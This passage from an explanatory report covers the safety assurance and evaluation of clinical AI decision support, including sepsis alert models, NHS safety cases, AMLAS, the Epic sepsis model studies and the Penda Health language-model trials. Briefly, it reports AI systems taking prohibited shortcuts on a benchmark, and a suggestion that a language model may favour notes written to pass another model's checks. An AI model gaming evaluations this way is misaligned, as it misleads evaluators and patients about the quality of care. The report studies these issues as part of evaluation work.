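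Automation bias fits the definition of use error much better than that of abnormal use, even if the manual tells doctors to check every recommendation. A doctor who trusts an alert too much usually isn't breaking a rule on purpose, and the experiments with clinicians show that the behaviour is predictable. Failing to examine a patient because no alert appeared is also use error, because the definition includes a lack of action. Even for abnormal use, the maker must still consider controls outside the user interface.

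To apply the standard, a manufacturer describes the users and their working conditions, identifies the scenarios in which a use error could cause harm, and repeatedly tests and improves the interface. The manufacturer runs a final test to check whether users can handle the selected scenarios safely. For a sepsis alert, the scenarios should include a convincing false alert, a septic patient with no alert, and a risk estimate based on missing data.

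These tests are better at finding design problems than at measuring error rates. FDA guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 participants from each user group. If all 15 reject a false alert, the true rate of wrongly accepting it could still be as high as 18%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. Participants also know that someone is watching them. Van Vroonhoven acknowledges that the probability of use errors is hard to predict, so a manufacturer shouldn't treat a perfect test result as zero probability of error in the risk calculation.

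### The NHS safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system as a whole is acceptably safe for a stated use. A risk file can list hundreds of hazards and controls without making that argument. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires a safety case from makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisations that use them.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. They also require a hazard log, which records each hazard with its causes, possible effects, controls and remaining risk, and a clinical safety case report, which presents the argument and evidence for safety. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that any health organisation considering a product can request the maker's documents and should receive them.

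The hospital then has to assess the product in its own setting. The maker of the invented sepsis model can document its sensitivity, but only the hospital knows whether a doctor is available at 3 a.m. to review an alert. Both parties keep their duties even after outside approval. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* describes a safety case for a decision-support interface that a national safety group fully endorsed, but the maker and the deploying organisation were still responsible for managing the risk.

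The logs usually rate likelihood and severity in categories, which can hide uncertainty just as an alert label does. "Low" likelihood could mean that a large study found few errors or that 15 people made none in a usability test. Recording the number of cases and a confidence interval beside the category would let readers distinguish between these situations.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI. Health bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England often describes them as mandatory. A revision could create a stronger duty for hospitals and suppliers. All 11 focus groups supported mandatory requirements, and participants consistently found current compliance checks insufficient.

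A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England asked whether requirements should depend on a product's risk and whether the standards should cover connections with other companies' systems, which would matter for pipelines with several suppliers. The question about AI concerned only the implementation guidance. NHS England expects changes to the requirements to come from a different set of questions, so AI may be covered only in the guidance.

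### Arguing that clinician review reduces a hazard

Suppose the safety case for the invented sepsis model claims that clinician review prevents at least two-thirds of false alerts from leading to antibiotics. The table outlines the argument.

| What the safety case has to show | Evidence needed | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every alert before treatment | Local records of alerts, reviews and orders | A standing order that starts antibiotics automatically |
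| The clinician has evidence the model lacks | The model's list of inputs and records of bedside examinations | A review that uses only the same chart entries |
| Clinicians reject at least two-thirds of false alerts | The rejection rate for the model's real errors, with a confidence interval | A test with obvious planted errors or unrealistic amounts of time |
| Clinicians seldom reject correct alerts | Outcomes of patients whose alerts they dismissed | No follow-up of dismissed alerts |
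| The software doesn't weaken care for unflagged patients | Detection rates for these patients with and without the software | A fall in detection once the alerts are on |

In the invented department, clinicians reject 665 of the 950 false alerts, or 70%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 73%. The lower end is just above two-thirds, so the result supports the claim that clinicians reject at least two-thirds of false alerts. If a test had included only 20 false alerts and clinicians had rejected 14, the rate would also be 70%, but the interval would run from about 48% to 85%, and the hospital could not make that claim.

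The last row of the argument fails, because clinicians find fewer of the unflagged septic patients with the software than without it. The claim about false alerts may still be true, but the hazard log needs a new entry for the 20 additional missed patients. ISO 14971 likewise requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control introduces new risks.

Neither training certificates nor a statement that "the clinician remains responsible" would support any row. In the Pakistani trial, training physicians in AI did not protect them from flawed advice.

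Critics of safety cases warn that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to collect favourable evidence. The British inquiry into the 2006 Nimrod military aircraft crash, which killed 14 people, found that those preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. Hospitals could make the same mistake by assuming that doctors catch errors. The last column of the table is a partial safeguard because the team has to look for evidence against each claim to fill it in, but an independent reviewer would be a stronger safeguard.

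### AMLAS: a safety case for the model

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) shows how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. It has six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the larger system and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Turn these into measurable requirements for the model.
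3. Show that the data are suitable for training and testing.
4. Justify how the team built and selected the model.
5. Verify the model against its requirements on data not used in its development.
6. Show that it still meets them after integration into the larger system.

Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the argument. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team returns to an earlier one. For the hypothetical sepsis model, the team might turn a requirement that few septic patients go untreated into a minimum sensitivity for each age group. In the data stage, the team would then have to show that the test set includes enough older patients with sepsis to measure sensitivity in that group.

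Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used parts of AMLAS on the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They defined four hazardous treatment scenarios and compared the system's recommendations with clinicians' past decisions. The system made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining with safety constraints improved its safety without reducing its overall performance. The study tested recommendations on past records, so it couldn't show whether doctors would follow the safe ones and reject the hazardous ones.

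AMLAS covers the machine-learning component, so doctors' behaviour is mostly an assumption about the surrounding system. SACE, a companion method from York, covers the safety of whole autonomous systems. A hospital using AMLAS for decision support still needs separate evidence about clinician review.

### What validation and reporting standards ask for

Several other documents cover the evidence behind a model. BS 30440 (2023) is a British specification for validating health-care AI, from the first idea to monitoring in use. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, and DECIDE-AI (2022) lists what they should report about early, small-scale clinical tests of decision support. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction-model studies. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, and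 the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, issued guidance for organisations that use AI.

| Document | What it asks for that bears on uncertainty | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| BS 30440 | Evidence of performance, clinical benefit and safe integration into care | Only if a buyer puts it in a contract |
| TRIPOD+AI | Confidence intervals for performance, including in key subgroups, and a plan for poor or missing inputs | Only if a journal requires it |
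| PROBAST+AI | A judgment on sample size, missing data, overfitting and how the study assessed calibration | No, reviewers choose to use it |
| DECIDE-AI | How often users disagreed with the system, and errors by the system or its users | Only if a journal requires it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Local validation, bias assessment, monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events | No, it is voluntary guidance |

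The standards mostly address uncertainty about a model's performance, and none has a general requirement for an interval around each patient's risk. TRIPOD+AI comes closest to addressing uncertainty in individual cases, because it calls for guidance on how users should handle poor or missing inputs. It also calls for developers to explain how they chose any thresholds, which would have exposed many of the arbitrary cut-offs that Gray and colleagues found.

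A reporting guideline makes a weak model easier to recognise but doesn't improve it. A developer could follow TRIPOD+AI fully while reporting very poor calibration. A low risk of bias under PROBAST+AI means a study's results are believable, even if they show the model is useless.

DECIDE-AI is the most useful of these documents for the safety-case argument because it covers how users responded to the recommendations. A study of the hypothetical department under DECIDE-AI would report that clinicians accepted 285 of the 950 false alerts. But it could easily miss their loss of vigilance toward unflagged patients, for whom there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

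### What laboratories have to know about their measurements

Medical laboratories already estimate uncertainty routinely. ISO 15189, the international standard for their quality and competence, requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of measured values, compare it with a performance specification and review it regularly. If an evaluation isn't possible or relevant, the laboratory must document why. It must give its uncertainty estimates to users who request them, but doesn't have to print them beside every result. Some countries, such as France, require laboratories to be accredited under the standard.

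Suppose a laboratory measures lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis, and gets 2.1 mmol/L. Repeated measurements of control samples vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the calibration material adds an uncertainty of 0.06. If the two are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

√(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10

Doubling this gives a roughly 95% interval, from 1.9 to 2.3. If a clinical rule treats values above 2.0 as raised, the laboratory can't be confident that this patient's value is above the cut-off. For tests that turn a number into a positive or negative result, ISO 15189 requires the laboratory to estimate the uncertainty of the underlying number using representative positive and negative samples.

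An equivalent rule for clinical AI could require developers to estimate the uncertainty of predicted risks near the alert threshold, or to document why they can't. Hospitals could also run a fixed set of cases through the software each day, as laboratories do with control samples. A changed result would reveal an unannounced update, but unchanged results wouldn't show that the model still suited current patients. Developers can use the laboratory's uncertainty figures as inputs for Monte Carlo propagation.

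The way laboratories calculate measurement uncertainty doesn't work for a model's predictions. A laboratory can measure one sample many times and compare its method with a reference material of known concentration. No reference patient has a certified sepsis risk of 16%, and each patient either has sepsis or doesn't. A fixed model gives the same output every time it runs on the same record, so repeated runs would suggest zero uncertainty even for a badly wrong prediction. Developers instead need calibration data from groups of patients and methods such as ensembles.

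### How engineers decide when to trust a simulation

Device makers also use computer simulations, for example to predict whether a hip implant will break under load. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, helps them decide how much evidence a simulation needs. The maker first states the question to be answered and the simulation's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. Simulations with higher model risk need stronger evidence. That risk depends on the simulation's influence compared with other evidence and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

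For this evidence, engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly (verification), compare its results with real tests (validation), and assess whether those tests resemble the intended use (applicability). Their treatment of input uncertainty ranges from not identifying it, at the lowest level of rigour, to quantifying it for all inputs and propagating it to the result, at the highest. The standard doesn't require a full uncertainty analysis for every simulation, but the maker has to justify the chosen level of rigour. Compliance is voluntary, although the FDA recognises the standard.

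The evidence required for clinical AI could likewise depend on the model's influence and the consequences of the decision. A sepsis model that orders antibiotics automatically has more influence than one that only suggests a blood test, so it should need stronger evidence. Developers can measure influence by comparing what doctors do with and without the output, and shouldn't assume it is low because a doctor makes the final decision. The applicability assessment would also have been useful for the kidney disease models that Eniolade moved from Vellore to Boston.

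Well-tested physical equations can give engineers reason to trust a simulation somewhat outside the conditions of their experiments. Engineers can also load an implant in a laboratory until it breaks. A statistical sepsis model has no comparable laws to support its predictions for patients unlike those used to develop it, and researchers can't withhold treatment to find out whether a prediction was right. Its developers therefore need more evidence from patients in the hospitals that will use it.

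In January 2025 the FDA adapted this approach in draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In the draft, the FDA asks developers to define the question and context of use, then assess model risk from the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision. A similar assessment for decision support would have to include the clinician's response, because that response determines how much the model influences treatment.

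## Testing and monitoring the whole pipeline

To find out how much a model influences treatment, a hospital has to observe its clinicians as well as the software. Most study designs cover only some of the stages between patient data and treatment, and the cheapest cover the fewest.

### What each study design can measure

Testing the model alone means running it on past records or written cases with known answers. This is quick and lets evaluators compare many models on the same cases. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The best system answered 76% correctly. Denying credit for correct answers when the system had taken a prohibited shortcut lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points and changed the ranking.

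Written cases also make the task easier because someone has already collected the relevant facts. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which language models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale, and describes its own Kenyan results as consistent with that. That lead shows what the models could contribute if clinicians entered the right information and used the answer well.

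In silent running, or shadow mode, the software processes data from live patients but doesn't show anyone its output. This tests the real data feed, including late and missing results. The alerts can't influence patient outcomes, but the test also doesn't show how clinicians would respond to them.

In a multi-reader study, several clinicians judge the same past cases with and without the software. In the British mammography trial of the R2 ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 60 cancers, giving 3,000 readings of cancers. The result is much less precise than if the readings had come from 3,000 different cancers, because another set of 60 might have given a different result. A third of the trial's cases were cancers, compared with well under 1% in screening, so the readers were probably more alert than usual.

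Researchers can also plant errors in the software's advice, as in the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians. This is efficient because the model's own errors may be rare. It measures how often clinicians accept the planted errors, but not how often the model makes such errors or whether its own are equally convincing. Planting errors in live care could harm patients, so these studies mostly use past or written cases.

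A cluster-randomized trial assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, to care with or without the software. Although randomizing individual patients would be simpler, a clinician could then apply what she learned from the software to patients in the control group. The trial compares patient outcomes under the whole pipeline with outcomes under ordinary care, but researchers can't explain any difference unless the software also logs what happened at each stage.

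| Design | Live data feed | Model's accuracy | Clinician's response | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No | Yes | No | No |
| Silent running | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-reader study | No | Yes | Yes, on past cases | No |
| Seeded errors | Usually no | No | Yes, to planted errors | Usually no |
| Cluster-randomized trial | Yes | Only with logs | Only with logs | Yes |

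Some studies combine designs. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The comparison therefore doesn't depend entirely on the health worker's notes. But a health worker who expects feedback may write a less careful first draft.

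### Sampling error in a pipeline estimate

Suppose a hospital tests the invented sepsis pipeline on 100 septic patients. The model flags 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. Clinicians accept 72 of the 80 alerts and find 10 of the 20 unflagged patients, the same rates as before, so the pipeline detects 82 patients in total.

pipeline sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × r

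Here, s is the model's sensitivity, a is the share of correct alerts that clinicians accept, and r is the share of unflagged septic patients they find. If a is exactly 90% and r is exactly 50%, a model sensitivity between 71% and 87% gives a pipeline sensitivity between 78% and 85%. This range is narrower than the model's because clinicians find half of the patients the model misses.

It is also too narrow, because the hospital estimated a from 80 patients and r from only 20. A simulation can include this uncertainty:

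1. Draw a plausible value of s given 80 successes in 100, of a given 72 in 80, and of r given 10 in 20. A beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, can supply these values.
2. Put the three values into the formula.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The interval runs from about 73% to 88%, more than twice as wide as when the clinicians' rates were fixed. The pipeline could be missing from 60 to 135 of every 500 septic patients.

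About 17% of the variance in the pipeline estimate comes from the model's sensitivity, about 49% from how often clinicians accept correct alerts, and 34% from how often they detect unflagged patients. Even if the hospital tested the model on enough records to know its sensitivity exactly, the pipeline's margin of error would shrink only from about 7.5 to 6.8 percentage points. Observing more clinicians at work would reduce it more. If the hospital takes the clinicians' rates from a study elsewhere, the interval will not account for any difference between the two hospitals.

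Showing that the software improves care takes far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 82% to 86%, a trial needs about 1,300 septic patients, or 26,000 emergency visits, in each arm. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so a cluster-randomized trial needs more. If clustering raises the requirement by half, each arm needs about 39,000 visits.

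### The rule of three

A hospital that has seen no harmful errors still can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If testing finds no harmful errors in 3,000 cases, the rule of three shows that the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a clinic network with 400,000 visits a year would have about 400 harmful errors a year.

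The rule assumes that reviewers would recognise every harmful error. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. It also assumes that errors occur independently, so 3,000 cases provide less reassurance if errors come in batches, for example when a laboratory feed fails for a day. After a substantial model update, the hospital can't assume the old count still applies.

### The Epic sepsis model

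Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. This was the version that missed more than half of septic patients in Houston. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

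Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the original model's poor results. One is that its inputs included antibiotic orders, which are a sign that a doctor already suspects infection. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which addressed this problem and which hospitals can adjust using their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

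Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. For a fair comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the septic patients in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
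| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of septic encounters flagged, counting those left out | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a predictive value between 7% and 14% on the same encounters. But a threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

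The last row follows from the row above it. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic during that hour and had no blood count. This is a reasonable way to test the model, but those patients still pass through the pipeline. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert.

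The model also produces a new score every 15 minutes, so its measured accuracy depends on whether researchers count patients or scores. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within four hours, the predictive value falls to between 2% and 4%.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons for 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, where the model ran silently and without local adjustment.

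| Method | AUROC | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| One score per hospitalization | 0.86 | 6 |
| Scores assessed every hour | 0.62 | 24 |
| Scores assessed every hour, with alerts muted for 8 hours after each alert | 0.53 | not reported |

Using one score per hospitalization favours the model. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts didn't count. Patients without sepsis also tended to have short stays, which left less time for a false alert. The hourly method avoids this problem but has no natural time window. Wong and colleagues assessed individual scores over a 12-hour window and got an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, so the model couldn't raise its AUROC just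 by giving higher scores early on, when sepsis is most common.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, while Tuttle and colleagues found that muting after an early false alert can silence a correct one later. Little is lost if staff respond to the first alert by putting the patient on a watch list, but muting could hide the warning that matters if they dismiss the first alert and move on.

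These studies measured the model's accuracy, not whether its alerts helped patients. A randomized trial of the original version in MetroHealth's emergency department, published in 2022, tested more of the pipeline. Patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts. A model with mediocre accuracy can therefore speed up treatment, although one small trial doesn't establish how the model would perform elsewhere.

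### The Penda Health language model

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In February 2024, Penda added AI Consult, a language-model tool, to its record system. Clinicians pressed a button to get advice on a patient.

Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024, when the tool used GPT-4o, and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases is about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers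 probably had different standards for harm. The panel classed 2.5% of the encounters as raising major concerns, and at that rate an audit of 99 cases would find none 8% of the time.

Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), whereas only 22% of the risks in clinicians' original notes were fully or partly removed after the model's advice. Many of the major concerns involved the model endorsing or overlooking a mistake that the clinician had already made. The model failed as a second check in those cases, but clinicians could "follow" its advice by changing nothing, while they had to change their notes to benefit from good advice. The difference between the two percentages therefore does not necessarily mean that clinicians preferred bad advice.

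In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of the tool that runs automatically as the clinician fills in the record. It reviews each part of the visit and shows a colour. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. The table shows how often they found an error for each final colour. For clinicians without the tool, it uses the colour the tool would have shown.

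| Final colour | What the tool shows | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell that clinicians can ignore | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up that clinicians must acknowledge | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours are informative about history-taking, diagnosis and treatment, but not about the choice of tests. A third of visits with a green tick still contained a treatment error, so a clinician who took the tick as approval would often be wrong. The error ratings are also uncertain, because two physicians agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error.

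The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, with about half of each clinic's clinicians randomly assigned to have the tool. In the main period, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The treatment figures imply errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

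At first, clinicians hardly acted on the tool's alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one final colour was red, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate began at 35–40% both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those who could not. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which chance could explain.

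The error ratings came from written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that a language model may give better ratings to notes written to pass another language model's checks. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

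*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. It randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

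The raw rates slightly favour care without the tool, but the adjusted result favours the tool, presumably because the patients in each group were unevenly spread across clinics. Neither result shows a clear effect. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

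The trial helps explain why fewer documented errors might not produce a measurable benefit. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study. Many patients in primary care would also recover regardless of what the clinician did.

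Reviewers judged none of the serious adverse events in the trial to be related to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no related events in 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 1,600, or roughly 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The trial team accepts that it can't rule out rare harms. Separate calculations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospitalizations would take more than 100,000 patients.

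### What to log after launch

Two patients died during the earlier Penda study, one in each group, and AI Consult had produced red alerts for both. One was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician saw the alerts, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements and the pop-ups were not reliably visible. The display may have failed, or the clinician may have seen the alerts and ignored them, and these problems need different remedies.

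A useful log records the exact output, the model version and inputs that produced it, and when it appeared on screen. It also records whether the clinician opened it, what they did and what happened to the patient. Hospitals also need to follow up a sample of patients who had no alert, because otherwise the log can't reveal cases that both the model and the clinicians missed.

Override rates are hard to interpret without outcomes. In the invented emergency department, clinicians dismiss 705 of the 1,350 alerts (52%), and 665 of those dismissals are correct, so a high rate does not necessarily indicate alert fatigue. A low rate can be just as misleading. Under Penda's coaching, the most compliant tenth of clinicians reduced their "left in red" rate to zero. If 4% of red alerts contain poor advice, as in the later trial, these clinicians were either following some of it or changing their notes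 until the alert went away.

Hospitals also need to track calibration, which can drift while a model still ranks patients well. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a simulated model whose AUROC stays near 0.83 for a year while its calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Regular checks would have flagged the model by the sixth month. In a real hospital, such a trend would be harder to separate from noise. If 30 of 100 alerts reviewed in a month are correct, the true predictive value could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%, a hospital would have to review roughly 750 alerts.

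### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

Monitoring compares alerts with patient outcomes, but an alert can change the outcome by prompting treatment. Suppose the invented department counts an alert as correct only if the patient later develops organ failure. Assume that every septic patient develops it if untreated, and that early treatment prevents it in half of cases. Clinicians accept 360 of the 400 alerts for patients with sepsis, so treatment prevents organ failure in 180 of those patients. The department then counts only 220 of its 1,350 alerts as correct. The model's predictive value appears to be 16% instead of 30%, and more effective treatment would lower it further. If developers retrain the model on these records, it may classify similar patients as low risk.

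The bias can also inflate the apparent predictive value, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers use to label sepsis. If 100 of the false alerts turned into recorded sepsis in this way, the apparent predictive value would rise to 37%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own study and note that the problem has no standard solution. They found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live, which is mildly reassuring.

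Every available remedy has a cost:

- **Hide some alerts at random.** Outcomes in the hidden group show what happens without the software. If the invented department did this for 5% of its 10,000 visits, the group would include only 25 septic patients. Twenty of them would lose a correct alert, and the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity would still run from 61% to 91%.
- **Run the model silently before launch.** Nobody loses an alert they already had, but any benefit arrives later and the results become outdated as patients and practice change. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts.
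- **Have clinicians review charts.** They can judge whether a patient had sepsis when the alert fired, even if treatment prevented organ failure. At ten minutes each, 1,350 alerts would take 225 hours, and the reviewers can be influenced by the treatment they see in the chart.
- **Estimate the untreated risk statistically.** Analysts can adjust for who received treatment, using patients already in the records. This works only if the records contain the important reasons for treating and if some similar patients went untreated.
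- **Compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold.** They are nearly alike except for the alert, and the hospital doesn't have to withhold anything. The result applies only to borderline patients.

A hospital that introduces software to some clinicians first can run it silently for the rest, as in Penda's shadow mode. This provides a comparison group without taking an existing tool away from anyone, but only until everyone has the software.

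### Following the uncertainty from output to action

Readers can trace a pipeline's uncertainty only if a study reports counts and intervals at every stage for the same patients. The table gives these for the invented department, including the weaker version of its second check.

| Stage | What to report | Invented result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Patients with missing inputs or no score, and their outcomes | None, by assumption | – |
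| Model | Septic patients flagged | 400 of 500 | 76–83% |
| Display | Alerts that appeared on screen in time | All, by assumption | – |
| Clinician | Correct alerts accepted | 360 of 400 | 87–93% |
| Clinician | False alerts accepted | 285 of 950 | 27–33% |
| Clinician | Unflagged septic patients found | 50 of 100 | 40–60% |
| Second check | Remaining septic patients found | 36 of 90 | 30–50% |
| Whole pipeline | Septic patients detected | 446 of 500 | 86–92% |

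The study has to link the records by patient, because multiplying results from separate studies would ignore the dependence between errors. It also needs a comparison group without the software to show whether 446 of 500 is an improvement.

Studies should break down their results by case-level uncertainty. The invented model gives 250 alerts for patients with an average risk of 88% and 1,100 for patients with an average risk of 16%. A study of it should report how often clinicians accepted alerts in each group and whether the screen showed them the difference in risk. If they accepted both kinds equally often, the model's uncertainty estimates weren't influencing treatment, even if they were accurate. For cases the software deferred, the study should also report how long patients waited for a review and how often the reviewer was right.
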